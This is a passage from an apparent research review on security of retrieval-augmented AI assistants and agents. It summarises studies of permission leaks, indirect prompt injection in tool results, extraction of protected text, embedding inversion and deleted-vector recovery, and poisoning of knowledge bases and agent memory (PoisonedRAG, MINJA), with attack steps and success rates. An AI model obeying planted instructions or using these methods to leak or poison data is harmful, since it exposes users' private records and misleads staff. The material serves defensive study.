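No forbidden passage got through at any collection size, but with late filtering the search was practically useless at 50,000 passages. Recall fell tenfold each time the collection grew tenfold, a regularity that probably reflects the artificial data. Databases that filter during the search kept a recall of 1.000 throughout. A real company would lose less recall if the people searching for a topic were allowed to read most passages about it. Late filtering could still become a security problem indirectly, if developers loosen the filter because the assistant finds nothing.

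In their review, Liu and colleagues cite work by Rohith Namboothiri in which fetching passages first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1 percent of queries. Arceo and Narsing's figure for late filtering was zero, but the two studies probably counted at different points. Arceo and Narsing counted only what was left after the filter. Namboothiri advocates "authorization-first retrieval", in which permissions determine which documents the search may consider. By that standard, fetching a forbidden passage is a failure even if a filter then removes it.

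If that is the explanation, both figures could be true of the same system. The search would fetch forbidden passages for most questions, and the filter would remove them all before they reached the model. The higher figure matters if something else handles the passages before they are filtered. For example, the application might write raw search results to a log that many engineers can read, or send them to an outside company's model for re-ranking.

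The evidence that filtering inside the database leaks less in practice is weaker than it appears in the review. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. One kept embeddings and access data in separate tables and combined the results in application code. The other did everything in a single PostgreSQL query. Over 1,000 queries, the split design leaked 0.2 percent of the time and the single-query design never did.

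That difference amounts to two queries. Budigi and Sirigiri also simulated the split design and the programming errors that made it leak, so the 0.2 percent depends on the errors they chose and doesn't measure how often programmers make them. Their argument for the single database is still reasonable, because that design leaves less code to get wrong. However, their example puts the permission test in the query, and a programmer could leave it out of the next one. PostgreSQL's row-level security is safer in this respect because an administrator attaches the rule to the table.

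Some developers use a model to decide who may see what, which makes the permission check unreliable. Liu and colleagues describe an AI-driven role filter that, on 389 queries, had an F1 score of 0.89, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, meant to catch confidential requests, caught only 74 percent of them when users did not name the project they were asking about.

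### A second search that skips the check

A permission check protects only the route on which it sits. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, studied systems that follow the usual search with a second one through a knowledge graph, a network linking passages to the people, products and organisations they mention. Such a system could expose an HR letter as follows:

1. An employee asks the company assistant about parental leave, and the first search returns the leave policy, which she may read.
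2. The policy names an HR officer as the contact, so the application looks her up in the graph.
3. The graph links the officer to every other passage that mentions her, including a warning letter to a salesman.
4. The application adds those passages to the context without checking permissions again.

Thornton built a synthetic company data set with 1,000 documents and four tenants, and asked 350 ordinary questions. When the application used only the first search, which checked permissions, no forbidden items reached the context. When it added the graph search, forbidden items reached the context for 334 questions, or 95 percent. On average, 16 of the roughly 110 items in the context were forbidden. When the application checked permissions again at each step through the graph, forbidden items no longer reached the context, and there was no noticeable delay.

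No attacker was needed, and when Thornton also tried planting documents to create extra links, this added little because shared names already connected the tenants. The rate was 70 percent on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 9 percent on annual reports from 20 companies. Thornton had to assign the tenants and confidentiality levels in both collections, so these rates do not measure real access violations, but they do show that the problem also occurs in real documents.

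Settings that look unrelated to security also changed the leak rate. A better embedding model raised it from 95 to 99 percent on ordinary questions, because the first search found passages that mentioned more names. In a separate run of 100 questions designed to cross tenant boundaries, limiting the graph search to 25 items prevented every leak. With a limit of 50, about 66 percent of questions caused leaks, and with a limit of 100, about 93 percent did. A small limit is a poor substitute for a permission check, because it works only by stopping the search before it reaches another tenant's documents.

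The application determined whether forbidden text reached the model, but the model influenced how much of it the user saw. In a smaller test, Thornton measured the extent to which names from the forbidden items appeared in answers. On the synthetic documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.32 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.15. GPT-4o scored 0.08, but on only ten questions, most of which it refused to answer. On the Enron emails, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.05 and 0.13. A low score is only limited reassurance, because a user who gets a cautious answer can ask again.

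### When the access labels are wrong

All the zero results so far depend on correct access labels. Liu and colleagues tested what happens without correct labels, using 192 documents and four small open models. They measured how many forbidden documents passed the filter and how many of those the model copied, counting any run of 20 or more tokens as copying. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

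| Access labels | Forbidden documents that passed the filter | Forbidden documents copied into answers |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% |
| Some missing, access allowed by default | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% |
| Some missing, access refused by default | 0% | 0% |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% |

In the second row, 12.5 percent of the labels were missing and 12.5 percent of the forbidden documents got through. Refusing access by default solved this, but slightly lowered the models' scores on ordinary questions, from 0.250–0.369 to 0.226–0.349. The policy cannot help when a label is wrong, because the software cannot detect the error.

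Thornton reports a more optimistic result, with no leakage from the graph search when up to 5 percent of labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues summarise the same paper as finding that such defences remain vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of labels are corrupted. Complete protection at 5 percent is also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' own experiment, in which wrong labels let documents through. A company would be unwise to treat 5 percent as a safe margin.

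Thornton also had an attacker put false tenant labels on planted documents, and the check still held. This is limited reassurance, because a false label on the attacker's own document does not expose anyone else's documents. The dangerous errors are wrong labels on documents that need protection.

### Permission checks on tool calls

Agents need similar checks when they act. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that issues each tool call a signed permit that lists the allowed action, the resource, the purpose and an expiry time. A gateway between the agent and its tools rejects any call without a valid permit. On AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks for agents that read planted instructions, the system lowered the attack success rate for every model tested. With GPT-5.4, the rate fell to zero on both.

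The permits limit which calls the model can make, but the model still chooses among those calls. A permit to send email, for example, has to be quite specific about recipients to stop a planted instruction from misusing it, but very specific permits can block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for these measurements.

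Existing tests give only a rough idea of those drawbacks. Arceo and Narsing's system made no errors on 48 test cases for its access rules, and *AgentCap* allowed every legitimate operation in its controlled scenarios. But researchers wrote these rules for simple, invented organisations, whereas a large company's permissions may have accumulated over many years and include forgotten exceptions. Arceo and Narsing warn that managing the rules becomes harder as tenants, roles and resource types multiply.

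Researchers also tend to test their own defences. Liu and colleagues assessed 118 studies of RAG protection and found only one whose evaluation raised little concern about independence. The proposed defence improved protection in 92 percent of the studies, but only 11 studies let an attacker adapt over several questions. These weaknesses are a serious problem for filters whose success depends on how hard the attacker tries. They matter less for a permission check, because there is a clear reason why the check should work and an outsider can repeat the test. The leak rates without a check deserve more caution, since they depend on documents and questions the researchers chose.

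### Adding retrieval to a model

Retrieval can also change how a model behaves when nobody is trying to steal data. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions, such as requests for help with writing malware, to eleven models. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and again with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the paragraphs made little difference. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

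Retrieval markedly changed the behavior of eight of the eleven models, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. Yet 94.7 percent of the sets of documents retrieved from Wikipedia contained no harmful answer to the question. For five of the models, the table shows results for these safe sets separately from the rest.

| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval | With safe documents | With at least one unsafe document |
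|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe documents made an unsafe answer much more likely, but they were so rare that 82 percent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents were safe. An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes a model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as using a passage about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Even a single retrieved document could noticeably change a model's behaviour. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions asked directly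 but works less well when they summarise documents, though they did not test this explanation.

The model still mattered a great deal. Models that were safer without retrieval mostly remained safer with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. Gemma-7B was bad at the task, which made it look like another exception. It refused 22 percent of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, and seems to have avoided many harmful answers in the same way.

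This experiment measured harmful answers, not leaks of private data, so it supports only a limited conclusion about exposure. It shows that testing a model's safety on its own can give misleading results for a RAG system that uses the model. Such tests can also overstate the risk. An and colleagues optimised strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions without retrieval, and most of these attacks failed when they added documents to the context. All eleven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

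### Where planted text appears and how long an agent runs

An agent must read a planted instruction to follow it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested how much an attack's success depends on which tool call returns the instruction. An agent running GPT-4o-mini received 20 office tasks, such as finding and summarising a financial report, with an instruction planted in the result of one of the first five tool calls. Rashidi counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen target, usually an email address, appeared in an action the agent took.

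| Tool result with the planted instruction | Successful attacks | Trials in which the agent stopped too early to read it | Success rate when the agent read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 2 | 12 of 18 |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 13 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

The attack's success rate fell from 60 percent at the first position to zero at the fourth, mainly because the agent finished its task before reaching the attack. For instance, when asked about the week's meetings, it checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list that contained the attack. In trials where the agent did read the attack, it succeeded about as often at the second position as at the first. There were too few such trials at the later positions to show whether the model became more resistant as it went on.

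Rashidi points out that two-thirds of the successful attacks came from the first tool result, and suggests cleaning only that result as an efficient defence. This is risky advice for other systems, because every task in the test was designed around three tool calls, and many needed only one. The company assistant might read twenty tickets in a row, and a customer's hidden instruction could be in any of them.

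The same limitation affects the test of turn limits. Rashidi capped the agent at three, five or seven turns and found almost no difference. Attacks through the first tool result succeeded 60 percent of the time with the two lower limits and 65 percent with the highest, a difference of one trial. The rates for the second and third tool results did not change. But even the lowest limit left enough turns for most of these tasks, so it rarely cut the agent's work short. A limit that stopped an agent halfway through twenty tickets would keep it from reading the rest, along with any instructions hidden in them, but would also leave the work unfinished.

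## Experiments on extracting private content

An attacker can extract protected content from a RAG system without planting or changing any documents. Some attacks need only access to the chat window, while others need a copy of the index, which an attacker might get from a stolen backup.

A permission check stops the chat-window attacks only if it keeps the protected passage out of the model's context. This is impossible when a publisher lets subscribers ask questions about its archive but not download it, because the model needs the protected text to answer.

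### Copying passages through the answer

In most extraction attacks, each question combines text about some topic, which steers the retriever towards certain passages, with an instruction telling the model to reproduce whatever it received. The attacker changes the topic each time to gradually collect more of the knowledge base.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared six attacks under the same conditions. Its knowledge bases held patients' questions to doctors, Enron emails, Harry Potter texts and Pokémon descriptions. The systems used three embedding models and four generators: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and small open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

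The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next topic. Three choose at random, using random sentences, tokens, or strings of tokens whose embeddings lie near randomly chosen points. DGEA looks for embeddings far from those of everything it has already extracted. CopyBreak alternates between new topics and guesses at the text just before or after a passage it already has. IKEA asks ordinary-looking questions, with no instruction to copy, and concentrates on topics that have produced answers.

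The benchmark scores retrieval and copying separately. The retrieval score is the number of distinct target passages the search returned, divided by the total number of passages returned, including repeats. If 200 questions each return three passages, and 300 of those 600 are distinct target passages, the score is 50 percent. The score therefore measures how efficiently the attacker explores the knowledge base, not what share of it leaks. The table gives averages over the four collections, in percent.

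| Attack | No defence | No defence, questions made more varied | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 25.1 | 11.2 |
| Random embeddings | 56.9 | 71.8 | 28.7 |
| DGEA | 60.9 | 67.2 | 24.0 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 27.7 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 35.5 | 31.3 |

DGEA explored best when there was no defence, but the attacker needs to know which embedding model the system uses. Its score dropped sharply when the attacker optimised questions for a different model. CopyBreak and IKEA use natural sentences, which worked about equally well whichever embedding model the attacker had.

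A similarity threshold discards passages that match the question too weakly. It more than halved DGEA's score because DGEA's strings of tokens resemble nothing in the knowledge base. It did little against CopyBreak, and IKEA's score rose, probably because the score is divided by the number of passages, which the threshold also reduced.

Once the search has returned a passage, the attacker still needs the model to copy it into its answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more than the small open models did, which the benchmark paper attributes to their better instruction-following. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked less well than a plain request because it often triggered a refusal. All four models tested date from 2024, and newer models may refuse more often.

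The amount of private information leaked per retrieved token also depended on how the knowledge base was stored. It was lowest for fixed-length chunks and highest for entity-relation triplets, because a triplet contains little except the facts.

IKEA shows the limits of measuring extraction by copied text. On a set of Vietnamese medical questions, the answers it obtained had only 2 percent word overlap with the retrieved passages, compared with 99 percent for DGEA. By that measure IKEA extracted almost nothing, even though the system answered its requests for information.

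### Recovering facts in other words

Suppose the company's HR files contain this sentence: "Following the hearing on 3 March, the company is giving Daniel Reyes a final written warning for claiming travel expenses on trips he never took." The assistant tells a colleague: "Daniel Reyes received his last formal warning in March because he billed the firm for journeys that did not happen."

A filter that blocks any run of eight words copied from the HR sentence would let the answer through, because the longest run the two sentences share is the name "Daniel Reyes". The colleague still learns who received the warning, when, and why.

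The testbed that Liu and colleagues used to study faulty access labels also measures copying and disclosure separately. Its 192 documents come from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and people wrote three questions about each document to check whether particular facts had leaked. The attacker never saw these questions. Another 64 questions, about other documents, measured how well the system still performed its normal task. The retriever always returned three passages, and the main model was Qwen3-8B.

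The researchers tested four controls:

- A permission filter removes documents that the user may not read.
- A threshold removes documents whose similarity to the question is below 0.5.
- A prompt asks the model to summarise the documents in its own words.
- An output guard deletes any run of eight tokens that matches a protected document, even if the model has put separators between the words.

The attacker could ask up to three questions, and chose each new one after seeing the previous answer, refusal or deletion. The table shows results for 40 documents that users were not allowed to quote. The copying column includes text that the model disguised and the attacker could decode.

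| Controls on Qwen3-8B | Sessions that copied a 20-token passage | Hidden facts recovered | Sessions that revealed which document was the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Output guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Summary prompt and guard | 0.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Permission filter and guard | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Filter, summary prompt and guard | 0.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

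The guard stopped the copying but did not prevent disclosure. Users were allowed to ask about some of the 40 documents as long as the system did not quote them, and the permission filter left those documents in place, so recovery in the last two rows does not mean that the filter failed.

With the guard on, the attacker had recovered 3.3 percent of the facts after one question, 5.0 percent after two and 48.3 percent after three. A tester who stopped after two questions would have concluded that the guard worked well.

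The 48.3 percent figure is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 36.7 to 60.8 percent that overlaps the interval for no controls. The figure also covers only documents that the search returned, so the rate for a whole knowledge base would be lower. Recovery was 62.7 percent for Wikipedia articles and 24.4 percent for scientific papers, and Qwen3-8B may have known some of the Wikipedia facts from its training. However, in a related experiment with seven questions and no controls, recovery was 43.3 percentage points higher when the source document was in the context than when the researchers removed it, so much of the information did come from retrieval.

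Liu and colleagues asked two people to compare a sample of answers with their sources, without telling them which model or control had produced each answer. With the guard on, the share of answers in which the raters found substantial recovery of the source's content fell from 66.7 to 38.9 percent for a second model, Phi-4-14B, and from 33.3 percent to none of 18 answers for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B result is not directly comparable with the earlier 48.3 percent, because the raters judged how much of a document had come through, while each hidden question asks about one fact. Leaking one fact is enough to disclose a private matter like the warning to Daniel Reyes. The automatic check was strict about wording and missed nearly half of the answers in which the raters saw some recovery.

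### Finding out whether a document is there

Membership inference works even if the system never repeats a protected passage, as *E-MIA* (2026) points out. It works because a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently about a document it has stored, according to the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), and an attacker can measure that difference.

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, assume that the attacker has a copy of the document in question and can see only the system's answers. Their attack has four steps:

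1. A language model writes five questions about details specific to the document.
2. The attacker puts these questions to the system.
3. A program splits each answer into separate claims, and another model checks whether the document supports each claim.
4. The program counts the answers that contain a supported claim, and treats "I don't know" as evidence that the document is absent.

A few answers can be strong evidence. Suppose an answer contains a supported claim 80 percent of the time if the document is in the knowledge base, and 20 percent of the time if it is not. If four of the five answers contain one, and the answers are independent, the likelihood ratio is:

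(0.8 / 0.2)^4 × (0.2 / 0.8)^1 = 64

That result is 64 times as likely if the system has the document as it is if the system does not.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical texts, each with 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents, using four small open models. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen stored document scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attack scored between 0.757 and 0.991. When they switched off retrieval on one model, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, so the signal came from the knowledge base, not the model's training.

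The attack identified between 31 and 91 percent of the stored documents at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of absent ones. Even at the 91 percent rate, many of the flags can be wrong if few of the tested documents are stored. If only 10 of 1,000 tested documents are in the knowledge base, the attacker would expect about nine correct flags and ten false ones.

The attack costs about two hundredths of a cent per document on Phi-4-14B and requires very little access. *DCMI* (2025) considers attackers ranging from one with a sample of the knowledge base to one with neither a sample nor access to the model's output probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker needs neither. But the attacker must already have the document, which limits what they can gain. The attack could not reveal the text of the warning to Daniel Reyes, though it could help someone with a leaked copy confirm that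 the letter is genuine. It could also help a publisher find out whether a company has indexed its articles.

Common defences had little effect. On one collection, adding noise to the output of Phi-4-14B lowered the AUC from 0.989 to 0.913. Rewording the questions, reordering the retrieved passages or giving the model protective instructions lowered it less. Adding the same noise lowered the AUC of an older attack, based on yes-or-no questions, from 0.756 to 0.518, so a company that tested only the older attack would have thought itself safe. The questions are also difficult to detect, and GPT-4 recognised only about 6 percent of them as attacks. A specialised detector caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88 percent of harmless questions.

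A differentially private index did better against a different membership attack. In a study that Liu and colleagues cite, it reduced the attacker's accuracy from 70.2 to 53.6 percent, close to random guessing, and made the system's answers 2.6 percent less accurate.

### Rebuilding text from stored embeddings

In 2023, Morris and colleagues showed that a method called Vec2Text can often turn embeddings back into text. Some organisations store embeddings instead of text because they believe this is impossible. In Vec2Text, one model makes a first guess at the text from the stolen embedding. The attacker computes an embedding for the guess, and a second model revises the guess to bring the two embeddings closer together. These steps repeat until the match stops improving. At its best, Vec2Text recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly.

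In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same method on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, allowing up to five rounds of revision. The table shows how many texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Instructions on health topics |
|---|---|---|
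| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The attacker needs the stolen embeddings and must know which model produced them, but does not need access to that model's internals. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

These rates do not apply directly to a company's knowledge base. A text of 60 to 80 characters is about one sentence, but a typical chunk is a paragraph or more, and longer texts are probably harder to recover exactly. The health texts were requests such as questions about symptoms, not patient records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover. However, an attacker rarely needs an exact match, and Elaasar and Lopes did not count the names or numbers their attack recovered from the texts it got partly wrong.

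Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which uses a few leaked embeddings to learn how to translate from the victim's embedding model to the attacker's own. Another attack, Zero2Text, has a language model propose candidate sentences. It needs no training or leaked examples, only the ability to send text to the victim's embedding model, which every attacker has if the victim uses a public embedding service.

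### What remains after deletion

Deleting a document from the knowledge base stops searches from returning it, but its embedding may stay on disk. Many vector databases use a search structure called HNSW, a network in which each embedding links to its nearest neighbours. Removing an embedding would break those links, so the software usually performs a "soft deletion", marking the embedding as deleted and skipping it in the results.

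Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three widely used systems and then deleted 500. ChromaDB correctly reported that the deleted records no longer existed, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged, from its index file. The FAISS index they used has no delete function. The evidence for Weaviate is indirect, because they could not read its file format and saw only that the files grew after the deletion. In all these tests, the attacker has access to the raw files, like a database administrator or someone with a stolen backup.

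The researchers then applied Vec2Text to the deleted embeddings. The results varied a great deal with the type of text:

| Deleted records | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of people's names, 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 artificial patient records | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth or record numbers |
| 100 real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing |

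Even when the reconstructed text contained the right name, its wording was usually far from the original. To check that the names came from deleted records and not from similar live ones, the researchers looked at 50 records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the database. They recovered identifying details from nine.

The attack model did poorly on real medical notes because it lacked medical training. After the researchers trained it on medical text, its score for overlap with the original notes rose from below 0.01 to 0.23, although the higher figure excludes some records. An organisation that keeps old backups is therefore also exposed to better attacks developed later.

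Soft-deleted records also still affect searches, because the search passes through them on its way to other results. In one test, 95 percent of result lists differed between soft deletion and true removal. True removal also made searches 4.3 percent faster, and Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to tell whether a record was really gone. The difference was 1.5 millionths of a second, which would be very hard to detect over a network.

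Rebuilding the index removes the deleted embeddings from the current files but not from earlier copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and reduced recovery to zero. The encrypted entries stay in the search network as noise, and the share of correct results in the top ten fell to 90.4 percent. The key has to be stored separately and properly erased, since an ordinary database deletion can leave it on disk. The method also seems to encrypt embeddings only when they are deleted, in which case an earlier backup would still contain readable ones.

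When a document is deleted, everything the application derived from it must also be deleted, including cached embeddings, triplets in a knowledge graph, and rewritten versions of the text. Some systems compress documents into small sets of additional model weights, and Liu and colleagues list these weights as another source from which an attacker can try to reconstruct the content.

### What the defences cost

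A strict similarity threshold is the strongest defence in the extraction benchmark. At 0.5 or above, almost every attack retrieved close to nothing, but the system also missed many relevant passages. A threshold of 0.5 was less effective in Liu and colleagues' testbed. With Qwen3-8B and seven questions, it lowered the share of recovered facts from 42.5 to 32.5 percent, while a score for finding the right answer to ordinary questions fell by 11.5 points. In another study they cite, a threshold reduced copying but cut the answer quality score from 0.39 to 0.13. A threshold is good at removing passages unrelated to the question, but it cannot protect the warning letter from someone who asks about Daniel Reyes, because the letter is the best match for that question.

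Asking the model to summarise worked well against copying but did not protect the facts. On the Vietnamese medical questions, it reduced the overlap between answers and retrieved text from 100 to about 4 percent for the random-token attack. In Liu and colleagues' main planned comparison, however, the summary prompt changed fact recovery on Qwen3-8B by only 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. It also lowered the accuracy score for ordinary answers from 18.6 to 14.1, although that score penalises long answers even when they are correct.

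A company can instead rewrite its documents before indexing them. In the extraction benchmark, a rewriting method called SAGE made answers less similar to the original documents than any other defence in that comparison. The researchers tried it only on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections because of the expense. They estimated that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. Facts that remain in the rewritten documents can still be extracted, and an assistant usually needs those facts. Rewriting also creates another copy that the company has to find when someone asks for data to be deleted.

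Redaction removes specific items, such as names or copied phrases. In tests on four small models, Liu and colleagues' output guard lowered the average score on ordinary questions by about one point at most. Replacing names and other identifying terms throughout a knowledge base reduces usefulness more, and can cut the share of relevant passages that a search finds by up to 35 percent. A more selective method still left a leak rate of 33 percent on questions about Enron emails, down from 63 percent. Filters can also work less well in some languages than in others. One that blocked extraction attempts in English let through 7.5 percent of those in Arabic and 17.5 percent in Swahili.

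Removing names from answers also doesn't protect a person whose name is already in the question. If a colleague asks whether Daniel Reyes has had a warning, the answer "Yes, in March, over false expenses" contains no name for the filter to remove.

Defences for stored embeddings have to hide the numbers while keeping search usable. Adding noise does this badly. In Chakraborttii and colleagues' tests, noise that cut the overlap between reconstructed and original text by more than half also reduced the share of correct top-ten results to 55.8 percent. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number does not work, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes. If the secret number is 7, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (4.2, 5.6), but an attacker can recover the original by dividing the result by its length. Rotating the embeddings with a secret matrix protects them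 better, but only until the attacker finds the matrix, which the server has to store to process searches.

Encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings is more promising. In one study in Liu and colleagues' review, it reduced the overlap between reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale, but the server can still see which embeddings are close together. In another study, an observer who watched search paths through the index could recover 18.3 percent of its links. Hiding those paths lowered this to 6.8 percent, but the searches then found fewer relevant passages. Encrypting the index does not protect the answers, since the model has to receive the retrieved passages as readable text and can repeat them to whoever asked.

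## Experiments on planting malicious content in knowledge bases and agent memory

An attacker can poison a knowledge base with just a false statement in a stored document, without hidden instructions. For example, someone might add a page to a company assistant's knowledge base that lists the attacker's phone number as the IT help desk's. An employee who asks the assistant how to reset her password may then call the attacker and read out her login details. A permission check does not prevent this, because she is allowed to read the page.

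### Two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k search results for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the passage, once in the context, leads the model to give the attacker's answer.

Their attack gives each condition its own piece of text:

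planted passage = S + I

I is a short false statement. A language model writes it, then checks it by using it to answer the question. S makes the passage match the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as S. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can optimise S further, but this made little difference to the results.

The researchers picked 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and chose a wrong answer to each. For every question, they added five passages to a knowledge base of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved five passages per question and answered with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. It gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions. The rate was 99 percent on HotpotQA and 91 percent on MS-MARCO, two other question sets.

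Attacks that met only one condition did much worse on Natural Questions:

| What the attacker planted | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question plus the false statement | 96% | 97% |

The choice of model mattered little. Across eight models, the success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 88 to 97 percent, with GPT-4 at 97 percent.

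The 97 percent figure depends on assumptions that favor the attacker, who can write to the knowledge base, knows the question in advance, and plants as many passages as the system retrieves. Planted text therefore filled 96 percent of the retrieved material, leaving almost nothing to contradict it. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to between 41 and 43 percent.

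Later experiments needed fewer malicious passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models with a single PoisonedRAG passage among ten search results. The attack succeeded on 37 to 38 percent of questions from the Natural Questions dataset and on 76 to 80 percent of those from RealtimeQA, which covers recent news.

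The gap may be partly because the models could answer fewer of the news questions without retrieval. They got 2 to 8 percent of RealtimeQA questions right, compared with 10 to 30 percent of Natural Questions. A company's internal facts are more like the news, since even a much better model would have to retrieve the help desk's telephone number.

The attacker does not need to predict the exact wording of a question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question before the search, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97 to 87 percent. The attack is also hard to notice by accident, because planted passages turned up in the results for only 0.3 percent of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers.

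### Attacks on a whole topic

Some attackers want to influence every answer about a subject. For example, a supplier might want to promote its products when staff ask the assistant to compare them with others. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on more than 80 controversial topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on both sides of an issue. They used a language model to simulate users and generate up to 40 questions on each topic.

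For each topic, the researchers took five documents that already argued for the side they wanted to promote. They made small edits so that the documents touched on more of the questions, then added a short string of words to raise their search ranking. The system retrieved three passages per question.

Another model rated each answer as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). Under attack, the ratings changed by an average of about 0.49 with Qwen2.5 and 0.48 with Llama 3.1, both small open models. Without an attack, they changed by about 0.24, because answers to controversial questions vary from run to run. The attack therefore accounts for a shift of roughly 0.25 on the two-point scale. The corresponding shift for PoisonedRAG, adapted to whole topics, was 0.09 to 0.14. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it does not by itself show that answers moved the way the attacker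 wanted.

A small user study gives some evidence that poisoned documents can shift people's opinions. Gong and colleagues had 54 students question a system about two topics, and poisoned the documents for half of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for people becoming vegetarian was 0.61 in the poisoned group and 0.45 in the other. Support for colonising space, which the attack aimed to lower, was 0.59 in the poisoned group and 0.76 in the other. With 27 students in each group, part of these differences could be due to chance differences between the groups.

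The researchers built the attack from the same simulated questions they later used to score it and report no results for new ones, so it is unclear how well the attack works on questions that nobody predicted. They did show that a handful of edited documents can affect many different questions at once.

### Poisoned agent memory

Many agents save past requests and the steps they took to handle them, then retrieve similar cases as examples for new requests. A false record can therefore change what an agent does in a later session, even if the attacker takes no part in that session.

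In AgentPoison (Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker writes records directly into the agent's memory, and they take effect when a later request contains a particular trigger phrase. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that attackers rarely have such access and usually cannot put phrases into other people's requests. Their own attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary requests to the agent.

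One target was an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker asks about patient A and adds that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent looks up B and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the request with shorter and shorter versions of the remark, and the agent keeps looking up B because it follows its own earlier examples. Eventually the memory contains a normal-looking question about A, paired with steps that look up B. When a doctor later asks for A's prescription, the agent may retrieve that record and return B's prescription instead.

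On average, 98.2 percent of the attack requests produced the false reasoning that the attacker wanted stored, and 76.8 percent of later requests about the victim went wrong as intended. The second rate varied by task:

| Task | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one patient for another | GPT-4 | 57.0% |
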